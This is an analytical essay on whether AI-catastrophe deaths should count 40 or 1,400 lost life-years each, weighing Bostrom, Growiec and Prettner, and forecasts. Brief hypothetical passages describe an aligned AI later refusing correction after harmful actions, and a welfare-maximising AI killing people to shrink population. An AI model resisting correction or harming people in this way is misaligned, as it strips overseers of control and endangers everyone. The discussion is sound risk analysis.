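Anyone who wants to count 1,400 lost years for each victim of an AI catastrophe has to argue from a forecast. The argument is short:

1. A death costs the victim the life she would otherwise have had.
2. People will build advanced AI anyway.
3. If advanced AI did not kill people, it would greatly lengthen their lives.
4. So a fatal failure of advanced AI costs its victims the longer life.

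Premise 1 is the deprivation account of why death is bad, and it isn't specific to AI. On this account, if a bus kills a man who had a month to live, he loses a month of life. Some philosophers dispute premise 1 because they doubt that anyone can lose a life that never became available to them. Most other objections are to one of the two forecasts.

### Whether people will build it anyway

Premise 2 is there to exclude a world without advanced AI, where 40 years would be the right baseline.

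There are reasons to believe the premise. Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a firm that relies on slow human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and they expect this competitive pressure to be even stronger among armies. They also collect forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people can. Our 33-year-old would be between 34 and 54 by then, so she would probably be alive to see it.

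Someone who thinks a global ban on advanced AI could work, however, rejects premise 2. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want nations to enforce such a ban. A ban may be unlikely, but the premise is about the world in which the catastrophe did not happen, and a ban is one way it might have been prevented. If a treaty had saved the victims, they would have lived ordinary lives, at least until the treaty lapsed, whereas if better safety research had saved them, they might have lived very long ones. The same deaths are therefore a loss of 40 years or 1,400, depending on how we imagine the catastrophe being prevented, and premise 2 amounts to a claim that a technical solution would have prevented it.

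If the premise is only that people will build advanced AI eventually, the conclusion is weaker for older victims. For example, a woman of 75 would gain nothing from an aligned superintelligence that arrived in 2060.

### Where 1,400 years comes from

Bostrom estimates that healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries die at a rate of 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. Most of these deaths come from external causes such as accidents. He takes a rate of 0.07 per cent and supposes that medicine could keep everyone at it indefinitely. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which he rounds to 1,400.

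The answer moves a great deal with small changes in the hazard, because the hazard is in the denominator:

| Yearly chance of dying | What might produce it | Life expectancy | Years lost if 8.2 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035% | AI also halves deaths among the young and healthy | about 2,900 | 23 trillion |
| 0.05% | The bottom of Bostrom's range | 2,000 | 16 trillion |
| 0.07% | His central figure | about 1,400 | 11.5 trillion |
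| 0.08% | The top of his range | 1,250 | 10 trillion |
| 0.17% | His central figure plus a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk from wars and other disasters | about 590 | 4.8 trillion |

Bostrom calls his figure conservative because a superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicides, and because he leaves out more exotic possibilities such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups. But the bottom row shows how easily the figure shrinks. Disasters that killed one person in a thousand in an average year would be a small danger compared with old age, but they would be the most likely cause of death for someone who doesn't age.

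Bostrom's figure depends on the hazard staying constant. Suppose a treatment held the hazard at 0.07 per cent for 50 years and then stopped working, leaving each survivor with the 40 years of life expectancy she had at the start. A person starting treatment could then expect to live about 88 more years. That would be a huge medical advance, but it is only about a sixteenth of Bostrom's figure. With his constant hazard, 70 per cent of the expected years fall more than five centuries from now, so the treatments, the factories that make them and a reasonably peaceful society all have to last that long.

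It also matters that the hazard stops rising with age. Halving a constant hazard doubles life expectancy, which is how Jones can speak of people living to 200 with half the present mortality. Real adult death rates roughly double every eight years of age, so halving them at every age would delay death by about eight years on average, because a person of 78 would then have the risk that a person of 70 has now. In rich countries about 5 per cent of 80-year-olds die each year, and lowering their death rate to 0.07 per cent would mean cutting it about 70-fold.

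Replying to critics online, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when building AI is quite dangerous. The figure follows from one simple assumption about mortality and is not his forecast of how long anyone will live.

He also considers a more modest case, in which AI adds only 20 years and remaining life expectancy rises from 40 years to 60. He suggests this might happen if ageing itself remained untreated. AI might cure several cancers and prevent most heart attacks, for example, while people still grew frail and died of something else. If everyone alive died, the loss on this assumption would be about 490 billion life-years, about 50% more than the 330 billion on present life expectancy. Someone who accepts all three premises but expects only this much from medicine would therefore count almost exactly the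 same loss for a typical victim as health statisticians already do when they use the World Health Organization's standard table.

### A payoff for building AI

Both of Bostrom's figures describe the life that people would get if they launched superintelligence and it went well. They are not his estimate of what a catastrophe would take from its victims. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, and by that comparison someone killed by the launch loses 40 years.

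Using the longer figure in a damage estimate may be legitimate, but only the three premises can justify it. Bostrom doesn't provide that justification, and he doesn't assume premise 2, since one of the two options he compares is never building superintelligence.

### Measuring disaster against a prosperous future

The economists Growiec and Prettner compare disaster with success. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses on behalf of humanity and can give up a fixed share of all consumption, every year forever, to be certain that AI goes well. They calculate the largest share worth giving up.

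They call the good outcome "cornucopia". In it, AI makes the important decisions, shares humanity's goals and keeps correcting its understanding of those goals as circumstances change. Machines do all the work. The economy grows by between 5 and 40 per cent a year, compared with 1.75 per cent without such AI, and humanity never dies out. For this part of their analysis, they assume that nobody can halt AI development, which is a strong form of premise 2.

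The planner would give up about 70 per cent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction and make cornucopia certain. With 30 per cent growth and future welfare discounted at 3 per cent a year, the share is 87.5 per cent. Even when there is only a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the start and another 1 per cent chance 50 years later, the planner would give up at least a tenth of consumption every year.

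These figures assume logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare however rich people already are. Growiec and Prettner think people are more cautious than this assumption implies. They find that with more cautious preferences, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly everything to make it safe, so they present the logarithmic results as a lower bound.

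It is tempting to take 70 per cent as a sign of how much a long and prosperous life adds to the stakes. The mathematics suggests otherwise. For an immediate risk, their assumptions reduce to

share given up = 1 − e^(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*))

where *p* is the chance of extinction, *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of subsistence, *g* is the growth rate and *ρ* is the discount rate. Only *g*/*ρ* reflects the boom that AI would bring. The ln *C* term is the value of going on living at today's standard.

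Their published results fit this formula if ln *C* is about 10.8, which makes present consumption around 47,000 times subsistence. That ratio is odd, and is roughly what you would get by measuring a year's consumption in dollars and treating one dollar a year as subsistence. With *C* that high, ordinary life is already so valuable that AI adds fairly little. If growth is 1.75 per cent instead of 30 per cent, the planner still gives up 68 per cent of consumption. If present consumption were 50 times subsistence, the planner would give up 75 per cent to secure the boom and 36 per cent to secure ordinary growth. The choice of comparison would then matter a good deal, though still by far less than a factor of 35.

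The planner also doesn't count anybody's lifespan. The welfare total covers humanity's whole future, including people not yet born, and no individual in the model ages or dies. So the result can't be divided into years lost per victim. Growiec and Prettner mention longer lives once, when they list their model's limits and say that people who expected to live much longer might discount the future less. A smaller *ρ* makes the share in the formula larger, so longer lives would increase the share indirectly, by making people care more about later centuries.

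### Surviving without success

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three, because only some of the many possible futures in which AI doesn't kill people include a treatment for ageing.

Growiec and Prettner set out the possibilities as a tree. The first branch is whether advanced AI arrives. If it does, the next is whether it takes over the main decisions, and if so, whether its goals match human welfare. If they match at first, the last is whether they stay correctable. When every branch is given an even chance for illustration, about 19 out of 100 futures end in extinction or permanent loss of human control, and about 6 end in cornucopia. The other 75 are in between, 50 without advanced AI and 25 with it but with people still in charge. These figures are not forecasts, and the right odds for each branch are a separate problem. But the tree shows that avoiding extinction and permanent loss of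 control does not necessarily lead to cornucopia, since only about 6 of the 81 futures that avoid them end that way.

A future in which people stay in charge could still include a cure for ageing. Growiec and Prettner think human decisions would slow economic growth in that future, but a research institute might not need an AI government to find a drug. Most of what follows applies whoever is in charge.

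### Keeping control for centuries

To live 1,400 years, people need AI that stays safe for that whole time, not only at launch.

Growiec and Prettner treat this as a separate problem, corrigibility, meaning whether people can still correct the system's goals, or the system corrects them itself, as new facts come in. They describe several ways an AI that began well could later kill everyone. It might release a pollutant whose danger becomes clear only after decades, and then refuse to change course. It might have learned a description of human needs that leaves out something vital, with no ill effects until new technology lets it cut back on that thing. Or it might stop working when nobody remembers how to run the machines without it, which would especially endanger people who relied on regular rejuvenation.

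Suppose the failure comes 50 years after launch, a delay they use in their own examples. Someone who received a perfect treatment for ageing on the first day would live about 49 more years on average, only nine more than her present life expectancy.

### A treatment for ageing

Even Bostrom's critics tend to accept his claims about biology. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom accuses him of recklessness but agrees that radical life extension looks very likely if somebody manages to build an aligned superintelligence. Bostrom imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every tumour cell without side effects and restoring worn joints and arteries.

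Each of those would be valuable, but curing diseases one at a time has diminishing returns, because a man of 90 whose cancer is cured still has a 90-year-old heart and immune system. For the hazard to stay flat, medicine has to keep repairing whatever makes all these diseases more likely with age.

Haggstrom could accept Olshansky's doubts about radical life extension, because Olshansky made an exception for medicine that markedly slows ageing. It is still unclear whether enough intelligence could solve the problem of ageing, or whether progress depends mostly on slow experiments in living bodies.

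Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in his optimistic 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might double the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Haggstrom describes the essay's central idea as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. That decade begins only when the necessary AI exists, so the fact that lifespans have not doubled since 2024 doesn't refute the forecast. Amodei calls that AI a "country of geniuses in a data center" and has said it might arrive as early as late 2026 or a few years after. His 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mainly about what could go wrong, including AI with the wrong goals, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs.

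A well-known, hopeful forecast from the head of an AI company is that lifespans will double, a much more modest success than Bostrom's. If that happened, a typical 33-year-old would have about 117 years left, and the death of everyone alive would mean losing about 960 billion life-years. That is three times the total on present life expectancy, but only a twelfth of the total on the longest baseline, 1,400 years each.

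### Trials and factories

AI may shorten the search for a promising molecule from years to weeks, but showing that the drug slows ageing still requires following people as they age, for example from 70 to 90.

Suppose a drug trial has two groups of 3,000 people aged about 70, and 2 per cent of the untreated group die each year (illustrative figures). After five years, about 300 of the untreated group will have died. If the drug halves the death rate, only about 150 of the treated group will have died, which is an obvious difference. If it cuts the death rate by a tenth, about 270 will have died, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. To detect the smaller effect, researchers would need a far bigger or much longer trial.

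Even the spectacular result would show only that the drug halved deaths for five years among people in their seventies. By the eight-year rule above, that effect would add about eight years of life if it lasted. No trial that finishes this century could show that a treatment keeps the hazard flat for a thousand years. An optimist could fairly reply that people don't need such proof, because they can keep taking whatever works and expect better treatments to follow. But the 1,400 years would then depend on a long series of successes.

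Researchers can avoid some of the wait by measuring signs of ageing in the blood or in cells instead of counting deaths. But a drug that improves these signs might not delay death, and the only way to find out is to wait. A superintelligence might understand the body well enough to predict a trial's result without running it. Regulators would then have to decide whether to believe the prediction, which would be harder for a drug meant for healthy people than for one meant for the dying.

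After that, somebody has to make the treatment for billions of people, and factories and clinics take time to build even with a superintelligence in charge.

### How many people would live to receive it

While researchers test and manufacture the treatment, people go on dying. Suppose an aligned AI exists today, but its treatment for ageing reaches everyone only after a delay of *t* years. Using Bostrom's assumption that people meanwhile face a yearly hazard of 1 in 40, average remaining life is

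40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40)

The first part counts the years people live while they wait, and the second adds 1,400 more for each person who survives until the treatment arrives. A ten-year delay lowers the average from 1,400 years to about 1,100, and a 20-year delay lowers it to about 865.

The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant hazard of 1 in 40 a year gives the right life expectancy, but it implies that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. Bostrom puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the population. Over ten years, about 8 per cent of people now alive would die, compared with 22 per cent under the formula. At the real rate, a ten-year delay leaves people an average of about 1,300 years of life.

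Individual losses differ sharply from the average, depending on whether a person would have lived long enough to be treated. With a ten-year delay, nearly all of today's 20-year-olds would live to be treated, but most of today's 90-year-olds would not. If a catastrophe killed everyone now, someone who would otherwise have died after nine years of waiting would lose only those nine years, even if AI would have gone perfectly for the people who outlived her.

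### Who gets the treatment

Readers of Bostrom's paper asked why he assumes that everyone gets the longer life, when rich people might keep the treatment for themselves or the country that builds the AI might refuse to share it. The treatment might also reach poor countries decades late, as many medicines have. Bostrom grants that citizens of the leading country and the people directly involved might benefit more than others, but he treats the question as outside the paper's scope.

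Suppose one person in ten would get the treatment and everyone else would live the usual 40 more years. The average remaining life would then be 176 years. If a catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people, the total loss is about 1.4 trillion life-years, and four-fifths of it falls on the tenth who would have been treated. For the other nine in ten, present life expectancy is the correct baseline even if AI goes well.

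Under this method, the death of a person who would have been treated counts 35 times as much as the death of her cleaner. This would bring back, in a far worse form, the unfairness that Murray designed his common standard to prevent. An analyst could avoid it by giving everybody the average of 176 years, but that figure would not describe what any individual stood to lose.

The treatment might reach more people. If machines do nearly all the work, making one more dose may cost almost nothing, and governments that pay for pensions and nursing homes would save money by keeping people young. Keeping the treatment from billions of voters would also be hard wherever votes still count. These arguments are weaker if power has become very concentrated.

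### Long lives that go badly

Some readers took the worry about power further, saying that Bostrom compares ordinary life with extinction and with happy longevity but leaves out the possibility that AI makes life worse than death. A small group might align the AI with itself and use it to rule everyone else for ever. If machines free the rulers from needing anyone else's labour or consent, nothing stops them from treating people as they like, and history gives little reason to expect that they would be kind.

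Other readers thought this too pessimistic. They argued that slavery was profitable because masters needed the work, and that this motive disappears when machines do everything better. A ruler who is mostly selfish, but not cruel, might give everyone a comfortable life because it would use very little of his wealth. The first group answered that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that over so long a period a few such people would be enough to bring about the outcome they feared.

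Bostrom's model cannot represent these futures because he assumes that life after advanced AI has positive value. This is a gap even if he meant to discuss only ordinary possibilities, since misery under a cruel government is one of them. Medicine that can keep happy people alive for a thousand years could also keep prisoners alive that long.

This matters for the baseline because, on the deprivation account, only good years count as a loss. If the victims would otherwise have lived 1,400 years in servitude, it isn't clear that they lost anything worth having, but a count of life-years would still put the loss at 1,400 years each.

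An AI that sincerely tries to promote human welfare might also fail many people. Growiec and Prettner point out that it would need a rule for combining different people's interests. If it maximised total welfare, it might fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living. If it maximised average welfare, it would prefer a small population, which they note it could achieve by means ranging from birth control to killing. Either aim could conflict with very long lives, because people who never die take up room that the AI might want to give to others or leave empty.

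### Whether people would want it

A treatment lengthens only the lives of people who take it, and many would refuse on religious grounds or because the idea of living for centuries repels them. A baseline of 1,400 years is wrong for someone who would have refused. Sixty years might be about right if she would have accepted the cancer cures and declined the rest.

Haggstrom suspects that ordinary people don't think in these terms. He says the average person would find it bizarre to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most people's wishes differ a good deal from the focus on their own well-being that Bostrom's analysis assumes. He himself cares about future generations, a concern that Bostrom's calculations leave out. So he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

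His point about consent doesn't affect premise 3, because people can lose something even if nobody had the right to gamble for it on their behalf. But if he is right about what people want, many of them would value the extra centuries much less than an economist's formula implies.

Bostrom considers a related view he calls the "full cup", on which it is bad to die before about 70 but there isn't much to gain by living far beyond that. Someone who holds this view can agree that AI would have given the victims 1,400 years but deny that losing 1,400 years is much worse than losing 40. This is an objection to premise 1, or at least to treating every lost year as an equal loss.

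He thinks the view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing strength. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf consistently underestimated how much they wanted to live. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients would give up even less time.

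That is decent evidence that people want the next year, even when they are old and ill, but little evidence about whether they would want a five-hundredth. Bostrom is probably right that someone who is healthy and still has her friends around would keep wanting one more year. She may then live a very long time without ever having wanted to live to 1,000.

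## Weighting the possible lifespans by their probability

An analyst who counts either 40 or 1,400 years assumes she knows whether AI would have ended ageing in time to help the victims. If she is wrong, 40 is far too low or 1,400 is far too high. Nobody knows this, so a natural compromise is to average the two lifespans, weighting each by its probability.

Weighting lifespans by their probability is close to ordinary practice. The 40 years in a status-quo count are already an average over people who will die next week and people who will die in the 2110s. The probability-weighted baseline adds the possibility that these people stop ageing.

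### The weighted average

Call *s* the chance that a person who escapes the catastrophe gets the long life. Many things have to go right for that, from finding a treatment to keeping AI safe for centuries, and *s* is the chance that they all do. If everyone else gets the ordinary 40 years, then

baseline = *s* × 1,400 + (1 − *s*) × 40

| Chance of the long life (*s*) | Baseline | Compared with 40 years | Years lost if 8.2 billion die |
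|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 years | 1.3 times | 440 billion |
| 5% | 108 years | 2.7 times | 890 billion |
| 10% | 176 years | 4.4 times | 1.4 trillion |
| 50% | 720 years | 18 times | 5.9 trillion |

Each percentage point of *s* adds 13.6 years to the expected loss, so an *s* of only about 3 per cent doubles it. Someone who is 97 per cent sure that AI would leave lifespans unchanged would still have to count about twice as many lost years as an analyst who ignores the possibility of longer lives. At 1 per cent, the long life adds fewer years than switching to the World Health Organization's standard table, which gives a typical victim 59 years.

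The formula has only two outcomes, but the same averaging works with more. Suppose a person has a 50 per cent chance of 40 more years, a 30 per cent chance of 60, a 15 per cent chance of 117 (the doubled lifespan that Amodei forecast) and a 5 per cent chance of 1,400. Her baseline is about 126 years, and 70 of those come from the 5 per cent chance, more than from the other three outcomes together. The baseline therefore depends much more on the probability an analyst gives to the longest lifespan than on how she divides the rest among the modest ones.

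### Allowing for the wait

If people have to wait ten years for treatment, only about 78 per cent survive the wait at Bostrom's yearly hazard of 1 in 40, which lowers the average remaining life in the success case to about 1,100 years, as calculated earlier. Using 1,100 in the formula lowers the baseline from 176 years to 146 when *s* is 10 per cent, and from 720 to 570 when *s* is 50 per cent.

This correction makes sense only if *s* is the chance that a treatment ever reaches the public. Some people will die before it does, and the lower figure of 1,100 allows for them. If *s* is instead one woman's chance of living to receive the treatment, it already includes her risk of dying first, and using 1,100 as well would count that risk twice.

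A ten-year wait may be optimistic. In the survey behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, by 2050, assuming that it comes before 2100. If a treatment for ageing followed five years later, the wait would be 29 years. With a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, only 48 per cent of people would live to receive it, and the average remaining life would be about 700 years.

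But using that hazard overestimates how many people would die waiting. At the world's present death rate, a little over a fifth of those now alive would die in 29 years, or perhaps a quarter if we allow for an ageing population. That would put the average nearer 1,100 years, so even a 29-year wait would shorten the long life by only about a fifth.

### Counting the risk of catastrophe only once

The baseline is the life people would have had without the catastrophe, so *s* has to be the chance of a long life given that the catastrophe does not happen. Similarly, when a bus kills a man of 30, we don't reduce our estimate of the years he lost to allow for the chance that a bus would kill him.

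Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone tomorrow, and people who survive have a 10 per cent chance of the long life. A survivor's baseline is 176 years. Before anyone knows the outcome, each person can expect 80 per cent of that, about 141 years. Removing the risk raises each person's expectation to 176 years, a gain of 35 years, or 20 per cent of the baseline.

The 10 per cent already applies only to people who escape, so it would be wrong to multiply by 80 per cent again on the grounds that the long life was available only if AI went well. Doing so would give a gain of 28 years. The error grows with the danger, so the more likely an AI system was to kill everyone, the less each victim would be counted as losing. At a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, the extra multiplication would reduce each victim's loss from 176 years to about 18.

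Conditioning on no catastrophe can also change *s*. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds advanced AI, and a 40 per cent chance that it kills everyone if they do. That leaves a 50 per cent chance of no advanced AI, a 30 per cent chance of advanced AI without a catastrophe and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone builds advanced AI in 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent, of the futures without a catastrophe, compared with 50 per cent of all futures. The more dangerous someone thinks advanced AI is, the larger the share of catastrophe-free futures in which nobody builds it, and the lower her *s* should be. An analyst who assumes that people would have built advanced AI anyway leaves out the futures in which nobody builds it and gets a higher *s*.

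The baseline should include the risk of a different catastrophe later on. If averting one disaster leaves a 30 per cent chance of another soon afterwards, the people saved can expect about 123 years rather than 176.

### What forecasters expect

No available survey or forecasting question estimates *s* directly. The closest is the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension* (2024). Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and in November 2025 the combined forecast of 88 users was 65 per cent. Taking that figure at face value as *s* gives a baseline of 924 years.

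The 65 per cent isn't conditional on avoiding catastrophe, so it needs a small adjustment. On a companion question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), 142 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent. People can use a treatment only if humanity survives, so the conditional chance is 65 divided by 98, or about 66 per cent. Substituting a much higher personal estimate of extinction risk into this calculation would be misleading. A 30 per cent risk would raise the conditional chance to 93 per cent, but only by combining one person's pessimism about AI with other people's optimism.

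The estimate has also risen a lot in a short time. In January 2025, 49 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability for the same question at 35 per cent, which would give a baseline of 516 years. The number of forecasters nearly doubled over the following ten months, so some of the increase may have come from new forecasters rather than news about biology. The question also assumes that AGI will arrive, and a treatment could count as radical life extension without ending ageing.

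Other questions are not conditional on AGI. On Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020), 104 forecasters gave a 58 per cent chance that average lifespan would be extended by at least 25 years. Longevity escape velocity, at which life expectancy rises by at least a year every year, is a much more demanding target. The estimate on Metaculus' *When will a country reach longevity escape velocity* (2021) was May 2054, when our 33-year-old would be 61. If only one country had reached it by then, most of the world's population would still not benefit.

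Forecasters were less sure that one success would lead to the next. On Metaculus' *Will longevity escape velocity follow the development of effective life extending therapies?*, 69 of them gave a 43 per cent chance in December 2024, with a spread from 10 to 70 per cent. Multiplying this by the 58 per cent chance of gaining 25 years gives an *s* of about 25 per cent and a baseline of 380 years. The calculation is crude because the two questions define the treatments differently, but it shows that forecasts from the same website can give an *s* far below 65 per cent.

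A panel of experts expected much less from medicine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026 in which the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, compared with 79 now. Even if everyone now alive gained the full 16 years, the baseline would be only 56 years.

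This is hard to reconcile with escape velocity in the 2050s. If American life expectancy started rising by a year every year in 2054, it would pass 120 before the end of the century.

The panel's forecasts for infectious disease also suggest that many people would wait a long time for a treatment for ageing. Even with rapid AI progress, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050, though doctors can already treat all three. Many of the forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths, and doubted that drugs discovered by AI would make the main difference in the near term. A treatment for ageing would have to reach patients through the same health systems, unless AI had made their countries much richer first.

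We still can't work out *s* from a median of 95 years. If people in America had stopped ageing by 2100, life expectancy there would be in the hundreds at least, so an expert whose median is 95 must think this less likely than not. She might give it a 1 per cent chance, which would make the baseline 54 years, or a 40 per cent chance, which would make it 584. For economic growth, the Forecasting Research Institute published a less likely outcome as well as the median. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, but gave a one-in-ten chance to growth of at least 10 per cent. A one-in-ten figure for lifespans would be far more useful for estimating *s* than a median.

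### When later years count for less

So far every year has counted equally, but people may value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, taken from health economics, which makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. The ratio of 35 then falls to about 14, and *s* has to be about 8 per cent, rather than 3, for the stakes to double. The range of curvatures he uses would put the ratio anywhere from 10 to 20. He applies these curvatures to years he has already discounted, and the underlying studies can't have tested anyone's preferences over real lives of a thousand years. Haggstrom thinks it would be very difficult to learn people's true preferences and build them into a model like Bostrom's.

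Discounting future years by 3 per cent a year has a much larger effect. At a constant hazard *h*, a life is worth 1/(*h* + 0.03) discounted years. That is about 33 for the long life and 18 for the ordinary one, a ratio of 1.8. (If everyone lived exactly 40 more years, the ordinary life would be worth 23 and the ratio would be the 1.4 given earlier.) An *s* of 10 per cent then raises the expected loss from each death by only 8 per cent, and even certainty of the long life would not double it. If life after a successful transition were also twice as good, as Bostrom supposes in some of his models, the ratio would be about 3.6.

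The "full cup" view holds that years past about 70 add little value to a life. Our 33-year-old reaches 70 in 37 years whether she then dies at 73 or lives for centuries, so the two lives differ much less in value than in length. If each year past 70 counted for a hundredth of an earlier one, 1,400 more years would be worth about 51 ordinary years, and 40 more would be worth about 37. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with ill health, and adds that AI could still improve the life of someone who gained nothing from living longer.

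### A small chance of a very long life

If every year does count equally, the weighted average depends largely on *s*, which nobody knows well. When *s* is 5 per cent, the long life supplies 70 of the 108 years in the average, and when *s* is 10 per cent, it supplies 140 of the 176. Raising *s* from 1 to 10 per cent more than triples the baseline, and the forecasts above can't show which value is nearer the truth.

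The problem gets worse if even longer lives are possible. A one-in-a-thousand chance of living a million years, perhaps as a backed-up copy of a mind, would add 1,000 years to the baseline. Bostrom notes that once we include the strangest possibilities, expected remaining lifespan may be infinite both with and without AGI. Expected lifespan would then be useless for comparing policies.

But leaving the long life out doesn't avoid the problem, because it sets *s* at zero, and the forecasts give less support to zero than to 5 per cent. People routinely insure against fires far less likely than that without knowing the precise probability. The objection is much stronger when the chance is one in a thousand or less, since a forecaster has no good way to tell one in a thousand from one in a million. An analyst can reasonably keep a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years in the average and leave out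 a tiny chance of a million. Discounting also removes most of the trouble, since at 3 per cent a year a million years are worth hardly more than 1,400.

The poor evidence about *s* is a good reason to publish a range, such as 54 to 720 years for an *s* between 1 and 50 per cent. Readers who disagree about AI can find the figure that fits their own beliefs and see how much it depends on those beliefs. Bostrom mostly takes this approach. He tabulates his results for initial risks of catastrophe from 1 to 99 per cent, and does his simplest calculation for both a 60-year life and a 1,400-year life, without averaging the two.

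However, a finance minister comparing AI safety with malaria nets needs a single figure, and there is a good mathematical argument for giving her the expected value. The baseline is linear in *s*, so its expected value depends only on the average value of *s*. If she thinks *s* is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent, she gets 176 years, the same as if she knew *s* was 10 per cent. Uncertainty about *s* is therefore not in itself a reason to reject an expected value.

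It is hard to know which average to use when estimates of *s* differ. Suppose three advisers put *s* at 1, 5 and 50 per cent. The mean is about 19 per cent, which gives a baseline of 294 years, while the median is 5 per cent, which gives 108. Using the mean instead of the median nearly triples the baseline, and the mean depends mostly on the most optimistic adviser's estimate.

Bostrom has a similar difficulty when he models safety tests, because his decision-maker needs initial odds before the first result. He gives equal weight to seven possible levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent, so the average risk is 50 per cent. Equal weights are convenient for exploring a model, but they would be a poor basis for a published estimate of the danger.

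An analyst can often avoid choosing a value for *s* by working out how large it would have to be to change the decision. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious life-year figures, safety measures costing up to $400 billion would bring Americans now alive about $330 billion in benefits. The benefits would match that cost if the baseline rose from 40 years to about 48.5, which requires an *s* of roughly 0.6 per cent if later years count in full. Two people who put *s* at 5 and 50 per cent can therefore agree that the measures are worth the money. But where a decision would change at an *s* between 5 and 50 per cent, present forecasts can't settle it, and a single expected value would hide the disagreement.

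## Letting the decision set the comparison

A minister choosing between policies may not need a baseline. She can list the possible outcomes of each policy, give each outcome a single value in years of life, weight those values by their probabilities and pick the policy with the highest average. She needs to estimate how long people can expect to live under each of her options, but not how long the victims of a catastrophe would otherwise have lived. The options she compares will differ from one decision to the next.

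Bostrom takes this approach to AI. People would go on dying if nobody built superintelligence, so he compares options that all carry risks, including not building it. Anyone who does the same doesn't need a single figure, and can use 40 years in one decision and 1,400 in another.

### Three outcomes and two decisions

Suppose the average living person has no years left if AI kills everyone, 40 if nobody builds advanced AI, and 1,400 if AI succeeds. Suppose also that building AI now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately and a 90 per cent chance of succeeding.

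A charitable foundation is deciding whether to pay for safety research that would cut the risk to 9 per cent. AI will arrive whether or not the foundation makes the grant. Without the research, the average person can expect 90 per cent of 1,400 years, or 1,260. With it, she can expect 1,274, a gain of 14 years. If success left her only 40 years to live, the same research would raise her expectation from 36 years to 36.4, a gain of about five months.

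A group of governments is deciding whether to ban advanced AI permanently. A ban gives everyone 40 years of life, while building AI gives an average of 1,260. If building AI succeeded but left lifespans at 40 years, the average would be 36, four years less than under the ban.

| Option | Average years if success means 1,400 | Average years if success means 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Build AI at 10% risk | 1,260 | 36 |
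| Build AI at 9% risk | 1,274 | 36.4 |
| Ban AI permanently | 40 | 40 |

Using the long lifespan makes safety research 35 times as valuable and reverses the case for a permanent ban. Someone who expects AI to end ageing therefore has reason both to spend much more on making it safe and to oppose giving it up for good. These positions follow from the same three numbers, though they can look contradictory because people tend to treat high stakes as an argument for every kind of caution.

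Building can beat the ban on average years of life even if success brings far fewer than 1,400 years. At a 10 per cent risk, building gives the higher average once success brings more than 44.4 years, because 90 per cent of 44.4 is 40, the average under the ban. If success otherwise left people with 40 years, a chance of about one in 300 of the 1,400-year life would be enough. A gain of 4.4 years is small to set against a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, and some people who follow the arithmetic will conclude that average years of life leave out something they care about.

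Comparing options also changes how AI ranks against other disasters. Suppose the foundation could instead remove one percentage point from the chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone before AI arrives. People who escape the war would still face the 10 per cent risk from AI, so they could expect 1,260 years. Reducing the chance of war by one point is therefore worth 12.6 years per person, nearly as much as the 14 years from safety research. An analyst who counts 40 lost years for each victim of the war and 1,400 for each victim of AI will wrongly think the AI grant is 35 times better.

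Real options are less clear-cut than a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay. Anyone still alive when the delay ended might get the longer life, so their treaty would not leave everyone with exactly 40 years.

If one company stops work while its rivals carry on, AI still gets built, so the 40-year outcome without AI is not relevant to the company's choice. Stopping only replaces the company's risk of causing a catastrophe with its rivals' risk. If its AI would carry a 10 per cent risk and its rivals' AI 15 per cent, stopping lowers everyone's life expectancy from 1,260 years to 1,190. If its rivals' AI would carry a 5 per cent risk, stopping raises it to 1,330.

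### Counting the same years twice

Analysts often describe outcomes as gains and losses instead of totals. This is harmless if they measure every outcome from the same starting point.

| Outcome | Years of life | Compared with no AI | Compared with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | −40 | −1,400 |
| No advanced AI | 40 | 0 | −1,360 |
| Success | 1,400 | +1,360 | 0 |

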